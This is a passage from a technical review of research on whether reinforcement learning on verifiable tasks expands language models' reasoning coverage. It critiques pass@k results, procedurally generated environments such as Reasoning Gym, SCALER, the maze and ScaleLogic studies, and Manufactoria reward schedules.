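Training can only estimate *p* from sampled rollouts. With eight rollouts per problem, the lowest nonzero estimate is one in eight, or 12.5%. At that success rate, pass@256 is already within 10⁻¹⁴ of 1. Chen and his co-authors conclude that once a problem has produced a single correct rollout, more training on it can make the model more reliable but can't add to coverage. Those updates still reinforce whichever correct answers the model happened to sample, which concentrates its probability on fewer and fewer solutions.

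A problem solved once in eight attempts may have a *p* well below 12.5%, because the model can get lucky. The team therefore also averaged the marginal value over all the values of *p* that could have produced each result, treating every value as equally likely beforehand. At *k* = 256, this average is 8.73 for a problem with no successes, 0.27 for one success and below 0.01 for two or more. The problems that the model failed every time account for about 97% of the total value.

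The assumption that every *p* is equally likely is too optimistic for hard problems. It implies that a model given 256 attempts would solve 97% of the problems it failed eight times. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, the real figure for the starting model is about half. The ranking still holds under any assumption about *p*, because a problem with fewer successes always has a higher expected marginal value.

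### Problems gained and lost on Qwen2.5-Math-7B

The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, on about 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with eight rollouts per problem. Training lasted 20 epochs (passes through the problems), or 140 steps. The share of training weight on problems with seven or eight correct rollouts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%, so most of the later training went to problems the model already almost always solved.

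After epoch 5, accuracy on the training problems kept rising, from 68.7% to 77.1%, but accuracy on held-out MATH problems stayed at around 72%. Averaged over two harder benchmarks, OlympiadBench and Minerva, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

To see how individual problems contributed to the average, the researchers tracked 976 problems from these two benchmarks and AIME 2025. They drew 256 answers to each problem from the starting model and from six later checkpoints, and counted a problem as solvable if at least one answer was correct. The starting model solved 711 problems and failed 265. By epoch 2, 70 of those 265 had become solvable. By epoch 20, only 38 of the 265 were solvable, and 152 of the original 711 no longer were. The net loss was 114 problems, or 11.7% of the 976.

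Most of the gains therefore came early, and the losses built up later. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) found a similar pattern in a different experiment, with 150 problems and 320 samples per problem. The model solved 91 problems at step 50. At step 275, it solved 58 of those and no others.

### Are the new problems only sampling noise?

Chen and colleagues use a version of Fisher's exact test to check whether problems with an unchanged *p* could have produced these gains by chance. Suppose the starting model got no correct answers and a later checkpoint got *c*. If *p* had not changed, each success would have been equally likely to fall in either set, so the chance that all of them fell in the later one is

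C(256, *c*) / C(512, *c*)

where C(*n*, *c*) is the number of ways to choose *c* items from *n*. This is 50% for one success, 25% for two, 3.1% for five and 0.75% for seven.

The same test applies in reverse to problems that the model lost. At epoch 20, the counts were:

| Correct answers out of 256, from the model that solved the problem | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 38 | 152 |
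| At least 2 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 32 |

More than half of the gains are based on one correct answer each, which is no better evidence than a coin toss. Three gains pass the 5% threshold, but that threshold is meant for testing one problem chosen in advance. When hundreds are tested, a few would probably pass by luck.

The paper also reports that 68 of the 265 problems were counted as solvable at two or more consecutive checkpoints. This is weaker evidence of learning than it seems. A problem whose *p* stays at 0.3% has a 46% chance of showing no success in the starting model's 256 answers and a 54% chance of showing at least one at each checkpoint, so it would often count as solvable at two checkpoints in a row without any learning.

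The evidence is much stronger for the losses than for the gains. If training had changed nothing, gains and losses would be about equally common at every number of correct answers. Instead, there were four times as many losses as gains overall, and more than ten times as many among problems with at least five correct answers.

A stronger test of the gains would sample new answers to the same problems, because choosing problems that a model has already solved exaggerates its accuracy on them. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* examined eight problems that a method called RL-Replace had solved at least once in 16 attempts, while the base model and the ordinary trained model had failed every time. RL-Replace's accuracy on these problems was 9.4% in those attempts but fell to 3.6% with 256 samples. The paper does not count the eight as beyond the ordinary trained model's reach.

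### Training only on failed problems

Chen and his co-authors also tested their explanation by changing which problems the model was updated on. In one run, they used only problems where all eight rollouts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the starting model's on two difficult benchmarks. In other runs, they used only problems with one, four or eight correct rollouts, and coverage fell more as that number rose.

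Standard GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong, so these runs give every wrong answer a reward of −1. This moves probability from the failed answers to others, some of which may be correct.

This result does not show that the model learned problems it could not solve before, because eight failed rollouts are weak evidence that a problem is beyond the model. A problem with a pass@256 of 99% still fails all eight rollouts 86.6% of the time. The run therefore trained on many problems that the model could already solve occasionally, and making those rare successes more frequent would also raise pass@256. More rollouts would better separate these problems from those the model cannot solve. If the model solves a problem in 5% of rollouts, all the rollouts fail in 66% of groups of eight, 19% of groups of 32 and almost none of BroRL's groups of 512.

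The team turned the idea into a training method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which weights each problem by its expected marginal value. They set *k* to 16 for this calculation, which spreads the weight more widely than *k* = 256 would. Problems with no correct rollouts get 67.1% of the weight, those with one get 23.3%, those with two 7.4% and those with three 2.1%. Training skips problems with four or more. BBG builds on an existing method, W-RF, which reduces the weight of correct answers to 0.3 so that the model learns mainly from its mistakes.

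The table gives pass@1 followed by pass@256:

| | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| W-RF, 20 epochs | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| W-RF, stopped after 5 epochs | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| BBG | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

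BBG keeps most of the gain in accuracy and avoids the loss of coverage, and stopping training early does much the same. Neither gives much evidence of expansion. BBG's coverage is level with the starting model's on three benchmarks, and its ten-point lead on AIME 2025 is three problems out of thirty. The marking rule also accepts a response if any of its boxed answers is right, so a response with several boxes gets several guesses. The team trained each method once, on a single dataset, and acknowledges that larger models or more varied training data might behave differently.

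### The two-stage account

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, recommend training longer, whereas stopping sooner would make sense if overtraining causes the loss. They think coverage shrinks in an early exploitation stage and can expand in a later exploration stage, which would explain why short runs and ProRL's long runs seem to give conflicting results.

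Their argument starts from the expected change in the raw score of an answer *v*, treated as a single token with probability π(*v*) and advantage *A*(*v*):

Δ*z*(*v*) = η π(*v*) [(1 − π(*v*)) *A*(*v*) − Σ π(*u*) *A*(*u*)]

The sum runs over all the other answers *u*, and η is the learning rate. The bracket simplifies to the answer's advantage minus the model's average advantage, which equals the answer's reward minus the model's average reward. An answer therefore gains if its reward is above the model's average, but the gain is proportional to the answer's current probability.

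They illustrate this with a toy model that has only three possible answers: a common one that earns some reward, a rare one that earns more, and a common one that earns nothing. Suppose the rewards are 0.8, 1 and 0. The changes in score, in units of η, are:

| | Probabilities (good, best, wrong) | Average reward | Change for good | Change for best | Change for wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.50, 0.01, 0.49 | 0.41 | +0.195 | +0.006 | −0.201 |
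| Late | 0.98, 0.02, 0 | 0.804 | −0.004 | +0.004 | 0 |

Early in training, the good answer takes probability from the wrong one, while the best answer's probability barely changes. Once the wrong answer has disappeared, the good answer is slightly below average, and the best one starts to replace it. In the simulations, which sample two answers per update, the good answer's probability also rises and then falls.

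The late stage depends on the two correct answers earning different rewards. Under a binary reward both earn 1, the average in the late row is also 1, and neither score changes. Yao and colleagues justify the difference with the probability ratio in GRPO's objective. But that ratio returns to 1 whenever the model samples new answers, and clipping limits the effect of changes in it, so it doesn't lastingly favor one correct answer over another.

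Rewards could also differ because one way of starting a solution leads to the right answer 80% of the time and another always does. The model can already solve the problem with the first start, so switching to the second improves its reliability. Coverage would grow only if the second start also worked on problems where the first fails.

The experiments on real models support the early stage better than the late one. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH with eight rollouts per problem. With GRPO, the entropy of the Qwen model fell and did not recover. It fell and then rose with GSPO, a variant that applies the probability ratio to whole answers, and with GRPO-N, which learns only from rollouts that score below their group's average. Rising entropy need not make more problems solvable. Pass@256 at the end of training was mixed:

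| Starting model and benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GRPO-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 88.0 | 72.6 | 72.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AMC 2023 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 26.7 |

With GRPO-N, the Qwen model gained six AIME problems but lost as much coverage as with GRPO on MATH-500, the benchmark closest to the training data. The table compares only the start and end of training, so it can't show whether coverage fell and then recovered. Results are also hard to compare between papers. With GRPO, the same Qwen model lost 15.4 points on MATH-500 here but 3.2 points in Chen's experiments, which used a different prompt and a more lenient marking rule.

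Longer training can also make accuracy collapse. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, trained Qwen and Phi models with five common recipes and found that accuracy eventually dropped abruptly in each, after a long period of apparent success. They offer a proof, under assumptions about the learning rate and answer length, that GRPO and two related methods tend to concentrate on a single solution strategy per problem. In their experiments, penalties for moving away from the starting model did not prevent the collapse. ProRL avoided a collapse for thousands of steps, but only with repeated resets and manual adjustments.

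### How learning one problem can damage another

Overtraining explains which updates don't improve coverage, but it doesn't fully explain why they reduce it, since making a model more reliable on one problem does not by itself make another unsolvable. One possible explanation is what Nguyen and colleagues call negative interference.

Because all problems share the same network, a small update on problem *x* with answer *y* changes the log-probability of answer *y*′ to another problem *x*′ by approximately

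Δ log π(*y*′ | *x*′) ≈ η *K* *A*(*x*, *y*)

*K* measures how similar the two problem–answer pairs are for the network. It is the dot product of their gradients, where each gradient is the direction to move the network's parameters to make that answer more likely. If *K* is negative, rewarding *y* makes *y*′ less likely, even if *y*′ is correct. If *K* is positive, penalising a wrong answer can make a similar correct answer less likely.

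The team measured this on Qwen2.5-Math and Llama-3.2 models during 500 steps of GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They drew four answers per problem from the starting model and tracked the probability the model assigned to them during training. The correct answers became steadily less likely, and each update interfered with other problems more than the one before. GRPO's clipping did not prevent this because it limits changes only on the problems in the current batch. Interference also correlated strongly with falling pass@128, but this adds little, since a model that assigns lower probability to its old correct answers will usually have a lower pass@k.

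Interference combines with a "winner-take-all" effect, where problems the model often solves produce the most correct rollouts and so dominate training. *POPE* (2026) describes the same feedback loop, in which a model sharpens on easy problems and stops learning on hard ones.

The clearest example is a shift in how the Qwen models reason. They solve problems either by writing code or by reasoning in words. Reasoning in words worked better on the training problems, but code worked better on Minerva. Training gradually replaced code with words on all problems, including Minerva, where the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@256 fell from 66.9% to 60.7%.

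SELF, the proposed remedy, trains only on problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong, and adds a penalty for forgetting the starting model's answers. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@256 on Minerva to 71.7%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 68.8% with SELF, better than the 65.1% it reached with GRPO but below the starting model's 70.7%.

### Where the explanations agree and differ

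All three groups attribute the loss to the model learning from its own samples, which favours answers that are already common. To counter this, BBG and SELF concentrate on problems the model tends to fail, while BBG and GRPO-N rely mainly on penalising wrong answers.

Chen's group reports the most gains in new abilities within the first few epochs, while Yao's group expects new abilities to appear after the common answers have settled. The results do not strictly conflict, because 140 steps might all fall within the exploitation stage. Nguyen's group did not look for newly solvable problems or explain how a model would learn to solve them, although SELF's higher coverage on some benchmarks is compatible with either view.

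Coverage does not have to fall. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning increased it in a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications for programs. On 300 problems with up to 256 samples each, the trained model solved 33 that its fine-tuned starting model failed, and failed only one that the starting model solved. If the difference were noise, gains and losses would have been about equal. The starting model was still catching up, though, as the gap shrank from 13.0 points at 128 samples to 10.6 at 256, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve.

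## Can reinforcement learning teach tasks that were not in the pretraining data?

Pretraining data includes a lot of mathematics and programming, so they are poor subjects for testing whether a model has learned something new. A model that solves an olympiad problem only after reinforcement learning may have seen the method, or even the answer, during pretraining. Researchers can partly avoid this by inventing a task and writing a program that generates new problems, whose answers the model cannot have memorised. They can also raise the difficulty until the starting model fails, then measure how much harder the problems can get before the trained model fails.

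How much an invented task proves depends on what is new about it:

- Only the problems may be new. A list of numbers that nobody has sorted before rules out a memorised answer, but the model may still know the method.
- The rules or notation may be new as well. Manufactoria, a family of coding puzzles in *RL Grokking Recipe*, requires programs in an unfamiliar syntax, so pretraining text is unlikely to contain worked solutions. The model can still borrow ideas from programming languages it knows.
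- The model may lack the skill, which means that it fails however many answers researchers draw from it.

A task designer can guarantee that the problems or rules are new, but only sampling from the model before reinforcement learning can show whether it lacks the skill to solve them. A model may be unable to solve long versions of a familiar puzzle, yet it may handle invented notation without further training.

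### From a seed to a reward

*RLVE* describes the shared design of procedurally generated tasks as an environment with three parts. A template holds the fixed wording of the question, a generator fills it with random content, and a verifier checks the answer. A difficulty setting controls what the generator produces, so a higher setting in a sorting task, for example, gives a longer list.

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Gym*, released a library of more than 100 such generators and verifiers, covering algebra, logic, geometry, graphs, games and other fields. The Reasoning Gym project page gives a leg-counting puzzle as its example:

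1. A researcher asks for ten leg-counting puzzles with the seed 42. The seed fixes the program's random choices, so anyone who uses the same seed and settings gets the same puzzles.
2. For the first puzzle, the generator picks one sea slug and one deer.
3. It adds up their legs, 0 + 4 = 4, and stores the answer with the list of animals.
4. It inserts the animals into the template, which asks for the total number of legs.
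5. The model answers, and the verifier compares its answer with the stored one. The answer 4 scores 1.0.

In Stojanovski and his co-authors' training runs, a correct answer earned 1.0 and proper formatting added 0.2. A model that gave the correct answer, 4, in the right format would earn 1.2. A model that counted four legs on the sea slug and answered 8 in the right format would earn only 0.2.

The third puzzle in the same set has one crab, two lobsters, one human, one cow and one bee, and its stored answer is 42. That total counts claws as legs, giving the crab and each lobster ten. A model that gave them eight each would answer 36 and be marked wrong despite correct arithmetic. Some of the improvement on such a task can come from learning the program's conventions. According to Reasoning Gym's documentation, NVIDIA used the library in ProRL and BroRL. Leg counting was one of the puzzles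 on which the first ProRL model became more accurate but lost coverage.

Many tasks have more than one right answer, so the verifier checks the solution itself. In the game Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 6, 4 and 2 and a target of 12, both 6 + 4 + 2 and 6 × 4 ÷ 2 are correct. The verifier only has to calculate the result and check that the answer uses the given numbers.

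The generators have settings that change a problem's difficulty (such as the number of points in a graph), its structure (such as the depth of a proof), or only its style (such as the names of variables). Stojanovski and colleagues argue that this design removes the worry about memorisation because no two generated problems are identical. That is too strong for small puzzles, such as spelling three-letter words backwards, because there are only so many words to use. The claim is reasonable for larger puzzles, but it applies only to memorising answers. Books and websites contain many arithmetic, spelling and logic puzzles, so most of the library's problems are new examples of familiar types.

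The library's results are weak evidence that reinforcement learning teaches models skills they lacked. On the hard settings, OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model trained for reasoning, scored 63.5%, and Llama 4 Maverick, the best general-purpose model, scored 41.5%. Stojanovski and his co-authors interpret this gap as a sign that reinforcement learning unlocks qualitatively different capabilities. But the two models also differ in their pretraining, size and developer, and the comparison doesn't include o3-mini's score before reinforcement learning.

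A more direct test is a controlled experiment in which the team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a fine-tuned model, on some of the games and evaluated it on one left out of training. Its accuracy rose from 0% to 3.3%, which they again describe as an entirely new capability. The evaluation had 50 problems and three runs, so 3.3% is five correct answers out of 150. This is weak evidence for the claim, because a model that fails 150 times in a row may still have a success rate of up to 2%.

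Controlling the difficulty of training tasks also helps. The team used two methods to teach the same model to spell words backwards. In one run, the program mixed words of every length from the start. In the other, it began with three-letter words and moved to longer ones each time accuracy passed 70% over 20 training steps. The model that started with short words learned faster and ended up more accurate at all lengths.

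### Turning programming contests into environments

Writing generators by hand is slow, and a model can run out of new things to learn from a single generator. *SCALER* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) automated the writing of generators by starting from a public collection of programming-contest problems. The model in training reads a problem with one specific input and has to work out the output itself, without writing a program.

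A second language model, GLM-4.6, builds each environment. It finds the quantities that set the size of a problem, such as the length of a list, and writes a generator that produces random inputs of any chosen size. Existing solutions to the contest problem then supply the correct outputs. The team kept only problems with a single correct answer that is a number, an array or a string. For each generator, they checked that several independent solutions agreed on the outputs and that inputs of the same size produced varied answers, so that the model being trained couldn't earn rewards by repeating one answer. From 4,973 suitable problems, they obtained 2,739 environments.

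These checks do not guarantee that a puzzle keeps its difficulty. In one of the paper's examples, the solver must find the largest possible total for a list of numbers after reversing the sign of every number in an opening stretch, then doing the same for a closing stretch. For −4, 3, −2, the best choice is to flip the first number and the last, which gives 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. But the generator printed in the paper draws only numbers from 1 to 99, so flipping never helps and the answer is always the plain sum. The generator would still pass the check for varied answers, because the sums vary. It also draws without repeating a number, which limits its lists to 99 numbers, so it could not produce the top five of the environment's 23 difficulty levels, which need 112 to 318.

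During training, a controller adjusts the difficulty *d* of each environment after every step:

new *d* = *d* + β × (accuracy − target accuracy)

β sets how fast the difficulty *d* changes, and *d* stays between 0 and the environment's highest level. Suppose the target is 50%, β is 1 and *d* is 2. Then *d* rises to 2.25 if the model gets six of eight rollouts right, and falls to 1.75 if it gets two right. When *d* is fractional, the program mixes the two neighbouring levels, so at *d* = 2.3 it takes 70% of problems from level 2 and 30% from level 3.

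The model trains on 64 environments at a time. The program replaces an environment when its difficulty has stopped rising over the last ten steps, when the model has spent five steps at the highest level, or when the model has got nothing right for five steps. A retired environment can return later. Replacing environments this way keeps the problems useful for GRPO, but it also steers training away from problems that the model always fails, so any new skill has to develop from easier versions of the task.

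Xu and his co-authors trained Qwen3 base models in SCALER's environments and tested them on five ordinary benchmarks. The 4-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 35.9% to 54.3%, compared with 53.5% after training in RLVE's hand-written environments and 52.0% after training on a fixed set of 7,500 competition problems. These scores measure accuracy, not coverage. SCALER's environments also give the model new inputs for existing public contest problems, which Qwen3 may well have seen in pretraining along with their solutions.

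### Mazes that the starting model never solved

Some researchers use images because they expect pretraining to have covered reasoning about them less thoroughly. *TRON* (2026) applies the same design to images, with 520 environments that generate a new image for each question. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025) used only mazes to look for problems that the starting model could not solve at all.

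The starting model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an already fine-tuned model that accepts images. It sees a picture of a maze with a green start and a red goal, and must write the moves (up, down, left or right) that lead from one to the other. The team trained it with GRPO on 4,700 mazes whose solutions had at most five steps and two turns, using eight rollouts per maze, then tested it on mazes with up to ten steps and four turns.

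They used a dense reward, because a model that never reaches the goal learns nothing from a binary one. A fully correct path earns 0.2 per step. A wrong path earns 0.1 for each step before its first mistake. The program multiplies both by a factor that depends on the number of turns. Without that factor, a correct five-step path earns 1.0, and a path that goes wrong at the fourth step earns 0.3.

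The table gives the share of mazes solved within one attempt and within 1,024:

| Steps to the goal | Starting model, 1 attempt | Trained model, 1 attempt | Starting model, 1,024 attempts | Trained model, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.3% | 74.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 61.1% | 69% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 27.9% | 32% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 29.9% | 17% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 7.6% | 0% | 100% |
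| 6 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 41% |
| 7 | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 14% |
| 8 to 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On mazes of up to four steps, the starting model solves more as it gets more attempts, so training mostly makes rare successes common. On mazes of five or more steps, it solves none, even with 1,024 attempts. In an earlier test with up to 512 attempts, Shen and colleagues also found that it solved no mazes with two or more turns. They conclude that training produced new behaviour, because the starting model had no successes for training to make more frequent.

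They say training tripled the model's range, from two steps to about six. The exact figure depends on the success rate used as the threshold. The starting model's range ends at two steps because its success rate per attempt falls below 1% on longer paths. By the same rule, the trained model's range ends at five steps, the longest path in its training set. With 1,024 attempts, it solves some mazes of six and seven steps, which it never trained on, but none longer. It solves no mazes with four turns, so its range in turns ends at three.

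The starting model did about as well as random guessing on one-step mazes and worse on five-step mazes. There are four possible moves, so a guess solves a one-step maze 25% of the time, and the starting model solved 26.3%. A five-step maze has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences. Random guessing would solve 63% of these mazes within 1,024 attempts if the length were known, and about 10% if the length also had to be guessed, from one to ten. The starting model solved none. A model that does worse than chance is making a systematic mistake, such as misreading the picture or writing answers in the wrong form. Its score of zero therefore doesn't show how difficult the mazes are, and correcting one such mistake could make the score rise suddenly.

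The trained model's 100% at five steps is also weaker evidence than it seems. There are only 132 possible five-step paths with at most two turns, so guessing randomly among them would solve almost every such maze within 1,024 attempts. The success rate on a single attempt is better evidence. At five steps it is 7.6%, ten times the rate from guessing among the 132 paths, and at four steps it is 29.9%, against 0.4% for random moves. The model has evidently learned to read the mazes to some extent, which it showed almost no sign of doing before.

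The model also seems to have learned more than the specific path lengths it practised. If applied as written, the formula that Shen and his co-authors give for choosing training mazes makes one-step and five-step mazes 38.5% of the training set each, two-step and four-step mazes 11.5% each, and leaves out three-step mazes. Yet accuracy on three-step mazes rose from 0.4% to 27.9%.

Mazes are familiar puzzles with simple rules, so the new part is the skill. The study meets one condition for evidence against the sharpening view, since the starting model failed on every one of many samples. It comes close to meeting the other on five-step mazes, but the trained model is right 7.6% of the time, so it does not yet solve them reliably.

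### What each doubling of depth costs

The maze study shows the limit that one training run reached. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much more training it takes to raise such a limit. Their generator, ScaleLogic, produces logic problems in which a model reads facts and rules and picks the one statement out of four that follows from them.

The words are random five-letter strings that change from problem to problem. A problem might state that Alice is tovak, that if she is tovak then she is melir, and that if she is melir then she is sundo. To conclude that Alice is sundo, the model has to chain two rules. The depth of a proof is the number of rules in its longest chain. The generator starts from each of the four statements and works backwards to the facts that would prove it. It then breaks three of the four proofs by removing or changing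 one fact or rule in each, so the model can't spot the right statement from its form alone.

The invented words prevent the model from using knowledge about the world, but the inferences use ordinary logic, which is common in pretraining text. The study therefore tests how far training can extend a familiar skill to new problems and vocabulary. The researchers varied both the depth and the logic, adding one feature at a time to simple if-then rules: several conditions ("and"), negation ("not"), alternatives ("or") and rules that apply to anyone ("for all").

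They trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, with its thinking mode off, separately for each logic and target depth. The reward was binary, and the training problems were an even mix of all depths up to the target. After each step, they tested the model on 1,000 new problems and noted how many steps it took to reach 90% accuracy. In every logic, the number of steps *T* closely followed a power of the depth *D*:

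*T* = *a* × *D*^γ

The constant *a* sets the overall scale, and the exponent γ sets how quickly the cost rises with depth. Doubling the depth multiplies the cost by (2*D*)^γ / *D*^γ = 2^γ, whatever the starting depth:

| Logic | Exponent γ | Cost of doubling the depth | Cost of doubling it twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then rules only | 1.05 | 2.1 times | 4.3 times |
| With "and" | 1.67 | 3.2 times | 10.1 times |
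| With "not" | 1.77 | 3.4 times | 11.6 times |
| With "for all" (and "or") | 2.60 | 6.1 times | 36.8 times |

The exponent for the logic with "or" but without "for all" is between 1.77 and 2.60, so doubling the proof depth multiplies the number of steps needed by between 3.4 and 6.1. If a model needed 100 steps to master proofs of depth 6, it would need about 210 steps for depth 12 with if-then rules only and about 610 with the richest logic. For depth 24, it would need about 430 and 3,700 steps, respectively.

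With if-then rules alone, each extra level of depth adds about as much difficulty as the one before. The researchers suggest that the model is mainly learning to chain one more step each time. In the richer logics, it also has to keep track of several conditions or possibilities at once, which gets harder with depth.

In every logic, a power law fitted the growth in required training with depth better than an exponential curve did. Under exponential growth, each extra level would multiply the required training by the same factor, and further progress would soon become impractical. Instead, more training kept increasing the depth reached, with no ceiling within the range of the experiments, although the richer logics required much more training. This result differs from ProRL's plateau at 3,000 steps, perhaps because ScaleLogic supplies unlimited new problems at each depth.

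The amount of training needed also depends on the training method. With "and" rules, an even mix of depths gave an exponent of 1.70 across three runs, so doubling the depth took 3.2 times as much training. When the researchers raised the depth gradually, the exponent fell to 1.33, and doubling the depth took 2.5 times as much. When they trained only on problems of the target depth, the exponent rose to 2.36, and doubling the depth took 5.1 times as much. Ordinary GRPO, with an exponent of 2.05, scaled worse than DAPO, the variant used in the main experiments. The exponents therefore depend on both the task and the training method, and a better method might lower them further.

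Training on proofs of one depth also helps with deeper ones, up to a point. In the richest logic, models trained on proofs up to depth 12 or 14 lost accuracy as the test proofs grew deeper, and were close to guessing at about three times their training depth. The maze model reached its limit much sooner, at seven steps after training on five. Wang and colleagues read their results as evidence that the architecture of these models can support long chains of reasoning, but no single run removed the limit on depth.

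The fits use a small number of depths, and each main curve comes from a single run. The team repeated some of the experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model. They present the power law as a description of the range they tested, not as a rule for all depths.

The multiple-choice format also limits what the study can show about missing skills. A model that guesses among four statements is right 25% of the time and would find the right answer within 16 attempts 99% of the time, so pass@k can't show whether the starting model could already handle deep proofs. Guessing also makes learning easier. A model that only guesses earns a reward on a quarter of its rollouts, and all eight rollouts in a group would fail only 10% of the time, so GRPO usually has something to learn from.

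## How can a model learn a task on which it never earns a reward?

The ScaleLogic models got some answers right from the start because their questions were multiple-choice. A model that has to write a working program doesn't have this advantage, and if all its rollouts fail, GRPO gives it nothing to learn from. To get around this, the September 2025 paper *RL Grokking Recipe* tests rewarding a small model first for partly correct programs and later only for fully correct ones.

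### A language with two machines

The experiment uses Manufactoria, a Flash game from 2010 in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a tape, a row of marks coloured red (R), blue (B), yellow (Y) or green (G). A factory can change a tape in only two ways. A puller removes the mark at the front and routes the robot according to that mark's colour, and a painter adds a mark at the end. In a short post, Sun, Cao and colleagues compare this to a Turing machine (a simple theoretical computer that works on a tape of symbols) that can read only at the left end and write only at the right.

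Players of the original game laid out factories on a grid. The team replaced the grid with a small text language, and every prompt explains the whole language before setting a problem. The prompt also includes this example, which accepts a robot only if its tape is a single red mark:

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `START start:` | The robot enters here |
| `NEXT entry` | It moves on to the node named "entry" |
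| `PULLER_RB entry:` | This node is a puller for red and blue marks |
| `[R] end` | If the front mark is red, remove it and send the robot to "end" |
| `END end` | The factory accepts a robot here if its remaining tape is empty |

A robot with the tape R loses its red mark, reaches the end with an empty tape and passes. A robot with the tape B fails because the puller has no route for blue, and the factory rejects any robot without a route. A robot with the tape RB fails because it reaches the end with a blue mark still on its tape. A robot stuck in an endless loop is also rejected.

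The team wrote 14 families of problems and sorted them into four levels, according to how well four popular language models did on them. These seven matter here:

| Family | Example | Level |
|---|---|---|
| START | Accept tapes that begin with BR | Basic |
| EXACT | Accept only the tape RBB | Basic |
| APPEND | Add RBR to the end of the tape | Basic |
| HAS | Accept tapes that contain RYY anywhere | Easy |
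| REGEX | Accept one or more copies of RBR, then an optional B | Easy |
| COMPR | Read the tape as a binary number (blue is 1, red is 0) and accept 13 or more | Easy |
| PREPEND | Put BR at the front of the tape | Medium |

The team gives three reasons to think that these problems were not in any model's pretraining data. First, solutions to the original game survive only as pictures on old websites, and the team created the text language itself. Second, the puzzles are new rather than copied from the game's levels. Third, the team argues that working with only two kinds of node requires strategies that ordinary programming does not teach.

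The first two reasons are convincing, but the third is weaker for HAS, the family at the centre of the experiment. Finding a fixed pattern in a string with a finite state machine, which here tracks only how much of the pattern it has just read, is a standard computer science exercise. The paper's sample answers from before and after training both include a plan to build one. So the model could already come up with the idea and had to learn to implement it correctly in an unfamiliar language.

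### What the starting model gets wrong

One of the sample problems is to build a factory that accepts any tape containing BRRR. The starting model's program checks for a B, then for three Rs, and rejects the robot at the first mark that doesn't fit. It therefore accepts only tapes that begin with BRRR, which would be correct for a START problem. For example, it rejects RBRRR at the first mark, although the pattern starts at the second. The model's answer also includes the false claim that the program accepts BBRRR, which it rejects at the second B.

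The trained model's program has the same chain of checks but recovers from a mismatch. Its logic is:

| Matched so far | Next mark is R | Next mark is B | Next mark is Y or G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | B | Nothing |
| B | BR | B | Nothing |
| BR | BRR | B | Nothing |
| BRR | Accept | B | Nothing |

On BBRRR, the second B leaves the program at "B", and the three Rs then take it to acceptance. Whenever a mark breaks the pattern, the program has to work out how many of the latest marks could still be the start of the pattern. This is simple for BRRR, because any B is a fresh start, but harder for a pattern such as GGRBB. On the tape GGGRBB, a program that starts over at the third G will miss the pattern, which begins at the second G.

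### From no correct programs to all of them

The starting model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an already fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters. The team trained it on 742 HAS problems and tested it on 100 others. Before training, it solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each. Those 12,800 failures are still compatible with an average success rate of up to about 0.02%.

Each training step used 48 problems with 16 rollouts each, or 768 programs. The team compared three ways of rewarding them:

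| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Binary | The success rate stays at zero |
| Dense: the share of tests passed | The reward rises for about 100 steps and levels off, with fewer than 1 in 10,000 programs fully correct |
| Dense first, then binary | Fewer than 1% of programs are fully correct for about 450 steps, then the rate climbs suddenly to nearly 100% |

After the third run, the model solved all 100 test problems. The team reports that 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 H100 GPUs. At that pace, the flat stretch alone would have lasted about 32 hours.

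The team switched to a binary reward to lock in exact solutions. GRPO's arithmetic explains why a dense reward is poor at doing that. Suppose a problem has ten tests and the model writes eight programs, of which one passes all ten tests, four pass nine and three pass five:

| Programs | Advantage of each under the dense reward | Advantage of each under the binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 that passes ten tests | 1.15 | 2.65 |
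| 4 that pass nine | 0.67 | −0.38 |
| 3 that pass five | −1.28 | −0.38 |

Under the dense reward, the four near misses get a combined push of 2.67, more than twice the push on the correct program, so the model mostly gets better at writing near misses. The binary reward favours only correct programs, but it has no effect unless the model writes at least one.

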